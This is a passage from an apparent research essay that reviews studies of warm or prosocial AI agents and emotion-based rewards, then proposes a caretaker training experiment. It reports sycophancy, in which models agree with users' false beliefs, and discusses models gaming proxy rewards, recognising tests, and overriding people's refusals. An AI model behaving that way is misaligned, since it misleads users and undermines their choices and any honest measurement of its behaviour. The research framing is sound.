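McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022), in *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, had people play a game called Coins with agents that had trained only against copies of themselves. Two players move around a small room picking up coins in two colours. A player gets 1 point for taking any coin, but if it is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. Selfish agents were trained to maximise only their own reward and took every coin they could. Prosocial agents were trained to balance the two players' rewards equally (a social value orientation of 45°) and learned to leave the other player's coins alone. The researchers also made a clumsy version of each kind of agent by overriding about half of its moves.

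In the first of three studies, 101 people played 12 one-minute rounds with the four agents. They earned 10 cents a point and lost two points, or 20 cents, for each coin an agent stole. They preferred the prosocial agents to the selfish ones, and of the two selfish agents, they preferred the one that was worse at collecting coins. Their ratings of how warm and competent the agents seemed explained about 44% of the variation in their preferences, while their own scores explained 36%. In the third study, 301 people played one round with a single agent and then chose whether to play the next round with it or alone. They were more likely to keep an agent they had rated as warm, but how competent it seemed made no significant difference.

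The prosocial agents treated people as they had treated their own copies, which is a kind of transfer to humans. But a person appeared in the game as just another coloured player, so the agents did not have to extend their concern to a new kind of being. The study is more informative about measurement. People chose partners partly based on how much they themselves had earned, but more on their impression of the partner. McKee and colleagues suggest that developers could train agents on such preferences, but warn that a measure tends to stop being a good measure when it becomes a target.

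### Rewarding a model for a simulated user's mood

In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to improve the mood of simulated users. They wrote 500 scenarios about problems such as academic stress and quarrels with friends. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, played a user with a personality, a goal and a hidden intention. After each reply from the model being trained, DeepSeek-V3 predicted how the reply would make this user feel and updated an emotion score between 0 and 100. The conversation lasted at most ten turns, and the reward was the final score divided by 100.

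The table compares Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with the best version they trained from it.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional support, simulated users | 13.3 | 79.2 |
| Everyday chat, simulated users | 37.8 | 62.1 |
| Mathematics | 77.8 | 76.6 |
| Programming | 26.7 | 28.0 |
| Following instructions | 70.4 | 68.6 |

The emotional-support score came close to the 82.4 of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger model. However, the main results all come from simulated users and language-model judges, with no human participants. DeepSeek-V3 played the users in both training and testing, so the model may have partly learned what DeepSeek-V3 rates highly. During training, praise and expressions of empathy became much more common, while advice stayed rare. That could comfort someone after a quarrel, but it wouldn't give the man with the tablets the advice he needs.

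The choice of simulated user also affected what the model learned. When Wang, Ma and colleagues trained it with more reserved and demanding users, it scored only 66.4 with ordinary users. It also did worse with demanding users, scoring 44.7, while the model trained with easier users scored 59.6.

Simulated users differ from people in consistent ways. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 tasks. The simulators were too cooperative, lacked realistic frustration and gave more positive feedback, which made AI agents look more successful than they were with people. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that tests with simulated users underestimated agents' success on the hardest tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), simulators trained for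 the purpose matched human ratings in 909 conversations more closely than ordinary models told to act as users. But ratings measure approval, so even a simulator that predicted them perfectly would not show whether people were better off.

### Warmth and accuracy

A chatbot that sounds more caring can also give worse information. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026; preprint July 2025), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's replies in 1,617 real conversations to make them warmer without changing their content. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten conversations.

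All five models made more mistakes after being trained to be warmer. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. The average rise was 7.4 points, below the range of 10 to 30 points given in the paper's abstract. The gap in error rates between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, and to 11 points when the user stated a false belief. Warm models were about 40% more likely than the originals to agree with a false belief, which researchers call sycophancy.

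To check whether any fine-tuning on these conversations would have reduced accuracy as much, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on replies rewritten in a cold, direct style. These models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than the originals'. The conversations themselves are therefore unlikely to have caused the drop in accuracy, but directness may improve accuracy, so the comparison doesn't show how a neutral style would have affected it.

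Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) added the missing comparison in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They fine-tuned three small models on 15,870 conversations from the same source, once with the original replies and once with warm ones. The table shows the percentage-point change in each model's score, first for the original replies and then for the warm ones.

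| Test | Llama | Qwen | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | −9, −9 | −9, −6 | −3, −2 |
| General knowledge | −2, −6 | −5, −9 | −14, −5 |
| Medical knowledge | −2, −3 | −3, −4 | −10, −9 |
| Honesty under pressure | −16, −8 | +32, +34 | −26, −11 |

Warm replies did clearly more harm than the original ones only on general knowledge in two of the models. Shi and colleagues conclude that most of the damage came from training on long chats that were very different from the test questions.

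The reply weakens the case against warmth but does not remove it. Before any fine-tuning, the three models already sided with the user on more than 93% of the sycophancy questions, so the test had little room to detect an increase. When Shi and colleagues fine-tuned on examples closer to the tests, using a warm tone throughout lowered all three models' honesty scores by 9 to 23 points. Matching the tone to the subject lowered two of the scores by at most 8 points and raised the third by 20. They also ran one small reinforcement learning experiment that rewarded empathy, and the model became more empathetic but less honest and worse at recalling facts. Wang, Ma and colleagues had trained the same Qwen model, but their tests covered mathematics, programming and instruction-following, so they would not have detected either loss.

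People may not notice the problem either. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports experiments in which people who got sycophantic answers about a conflict became more convinced they were right and less willing to repair it. Yet they rated those answers as better, trusted the AI more and were more willing to use it again. A developer who trained a caretaker on ratings like these would reward it for making people less willing to repair their conflicts. Sycophancy can be reduced. The researchers found that telling a model to start its answer with "wait a minute" makes it more critical, according to Stanford (2026).

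### Grading answers and following people

Benchmarks for human flourishing mostly grade what a model writes. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) describes the Flourishing AI Benchmark, which has 1,229 questions on seven parts of life, from close relationships to financial stability. Language models grade the subjective answers.

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) went further by grading whole conversations with simulated teenagers and adults. Ten models showed the desired behaviour in 68.7% of the relevant conversations but avoided the harmful behaviour in only 53.1%. Some failures appeared only after the user kept pressing. For example, a simulated user who felt unheard by a sister repeatedly asked Gemini 3.7 Flash to compare itself with her, until it called itself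 a better outlet "than a flawed human conversation". The automated judge agreed with most human experts in 83.3% of the cases used for the comparison. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues say that these measures are proxies, and that passing a test of support for users' agency does not show that anyone became more independent.

Other researchers have followed real people. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) studied advice, and *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk and colleagues, 2025) studied chatbots that try to form a relationship with the user. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) tested the companion app Replika, and *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) tested Flourish, an app designed to improve well-being. *AI emotional support is better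 only when chosen* (2026) examined how daily chats affect people's choice of confidant, and *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed people who already used companion chatbots.

| Study | What people did | Compared with | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hilliard and colleagues | No people took part | Other models | Text only |
| Archiwaranguprok and colleagues | Simulated users only | Other models | Text only |
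| *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* | Chatted daily for 28 days | Other conversation topics | Preference for AI or human support |
| Luettgau and colleagues | Discussed a problem for 20 minutes | Chatting about hobbies | Well-being two to three weeks later |
| Kirk and colleagues | Used a chatbot for up to four weeks | Less relationship-seeking chatbots | Attachment and psychosocial health |
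| *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* | Used Replika for 21 days | Word games | Loneliness, self-esteem and social health |
| *AI for Proactive Mental Health* | Used Flourish for a semester | A control group | Well-being |
| *Living with AI Companions* | Used companion chatbots as they liked | Lighter users | Well-being and time with others |

The advice trial shows that how often people follow an AI's advice can be a poor measure of how much it benefits them. Luettgau and colleagues had 2,302 people in the UK talk to GPT-4o. About 75% of those who discussed a personal problem later said they had followed its advice, and the figure was above 60% even for high-stakes advice. Their well-being, a combined measure from ten questionnaires, was slightly lower than the hobby group's straight after the conversation and no different at the follow-up. Everyone in the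 trial talked to a chatbot, however, so it can't show whether either conversation was better than none.

Kirk and colleagues ran trials with 3,534 people and found that the desire to keep using a relationship-seeking chatbot gradually became less tied to enjoying it. Four weeks of use had no discernible benefit for psychosocial health. The Flourish trial did report gains in well-being, so a purpose-built system may do better than a general chatbot. In *Living with AI Companions*, heavier use predicted lower well-being at a later survey, but people chose how much to use the chatbots, so other differences between heavy and light users could explain the link.

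*Position* (2026), a paper calling for language models optimised for well-being, proposes asking willing users how they are doing days or weeks after a conversation. It suggests using the answers for evaluation first, and for training only after researchers have validated them. This order matters because a model could learn to game a follow-up score used as a reward, as it can with other scores.

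### A direct test of the caretaker proposal

The design below would test whether training a language model to look after simulated dependents makes people better off. It combines the experiments described so far, but nobody has published or run it, and its numbers are illustrative.

Researchers would train several copies of one language model, each for the same number of steps, in a text version of the berry field. Each copy would read descriptions of the field and reply with commands. As before, a run lasts 1,000 ticks, and the model can store 500 berries if it makes no deliveries or 250 if it makes one every 20 ticks.

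| Version | What is in the den | What earns reward | Best total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caretaker | A dependent that can never repay | Stored berries, plus 10 points for every 20 ticks it stays alive | 750, with deliveries |
| Task only | The same dependent | Stored berries | 500, without deliveries |
| Partner | An agent that adds 10 berries to the store after each meal | Stored berries | 750, with deliveries |
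| Object | A stove that burns a berry every 20 ticks | Stored berries, plus 10 points for every 20 ticks it stays lit | 750, with deliveries |

Three of the versions would learn to make the same journeys for the same total reward. If only the caretaker version later treated people better, the cause couldn't be practice at making deliveries or a habit of helping those who repay. The task-only version would show whether being around a needy dependent is enough to make a model treat people better. OpenAI's same-data control suggests it isn't. But the task-only version would also learn to neglect the dependent, so the researchers would have to test the original model too. Otherwise they might mistake damage to the task-only version for a benefit of caretaking.

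The worlds should contain no humans, parents or moral advice, and the descriptions should differ only where the four versions require it. The landscape, the dependents' appearance and their needs should vary. Each version would need at least five separate training runs, because even a thousand questions put to one trained model would not show how another run would turn out. Before testing how the caretaker version treats humans, the researchers should check that it looks after unfamiliar dependents in new worlds. If it doesn't, it hasn't learned to care for dependents in general, and its treatment of humans would be little evidence about whether such care transfers.

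The tests on human welfare would use situations absent from training:

- In simulated jobs, the model would have power over people and something to gain by neglecting them. For instance, it might schedule repairs for a block of flats and score a point for each job closed, while a tenant who never complains is stuck upstairs without a working lift. The score would depend on what happened to the tenant, whatever the model wrote.
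- In conversations, a competent adult would turn down help, or a sad user would state a false medical belief. These would test respect for people's choices and willingness to correct them.
- In a randomised trial, real people would bring the model a household bill that contains an error. The model would also have records to sort for points, and every message to the person would leave it less time for them.

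Four weeks after the trial, the researchers would record how much money each person had recovered, whether they could deal with a second bill alone, and how they scored on an established well-being questionnaire. They would also ask how much people had liked the model, but report that separately. Neither the participants nor the assessors would know which version anyone had used, and one group would get no AI help. Using real people would also make it harder for a model to recognise the trial as a test. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues used simulated users and could not rule out that the models had recognised the test.

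A trial like this is feasible if the benefit is fairly large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups, researchers need roughly 16/d² people in each. If d is 0.2, that is 400 people per group, or 2,400 across all six groups (the four versions, the original model and the group without AI). Luettgau and colleagues recruited almost as many. If d is 0.05, the trial would need 38,400 people. Differences between training runs would raise both totals.

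After the first round of tests, the researchers would train every version on the same mathematics and programming problems, rewarding only correct answers. They would then repeat the tests with new cases and the trial with new participants. In a harsher retest, they would return copies of the caretaker version to the berry field and reward only stored berries, so that further learning favoured neglect.

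The researchers should publish their predictions beforehand, including what would count against the proposal.

| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| People do better with the caretaker version than with any other, including the original model | Care transferred from simulated dependents to humans |
| The caretaker and object versions do equally well | The model learned to keep things running |
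| The caretaker and partner versions do equally well, even for people who can't repay | Practice at helping is enough, and powerless dependents add nothing |
| The caretaker version helps new dependents but treats people no better than the original model does | Its care stops at simulated beings |
| People like the caretaker version more but are no better off | It learned to please |
| People are safer, but the model overrides their refusals | It learned to protect people without respecting their choices |
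| The advantage disappears after the mathematics and programming | Care transferred but did not last |

Finding no difference between the versions would count against transfer only if the trial was large enough to rule out a worthwhile benefit and the tests were hard enough to leave room for improvement. A current model may already help the tenant in nearly every run, so the researchers should choose cases in which the original model helps about half the time.

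They could also train another copy for the same length of time on conversations that reward treating people well. If people did better with that copy than with the caretaker version, developers would have little practical reason to use simulated dependents, even if the caretaker version's care had extended to humans.
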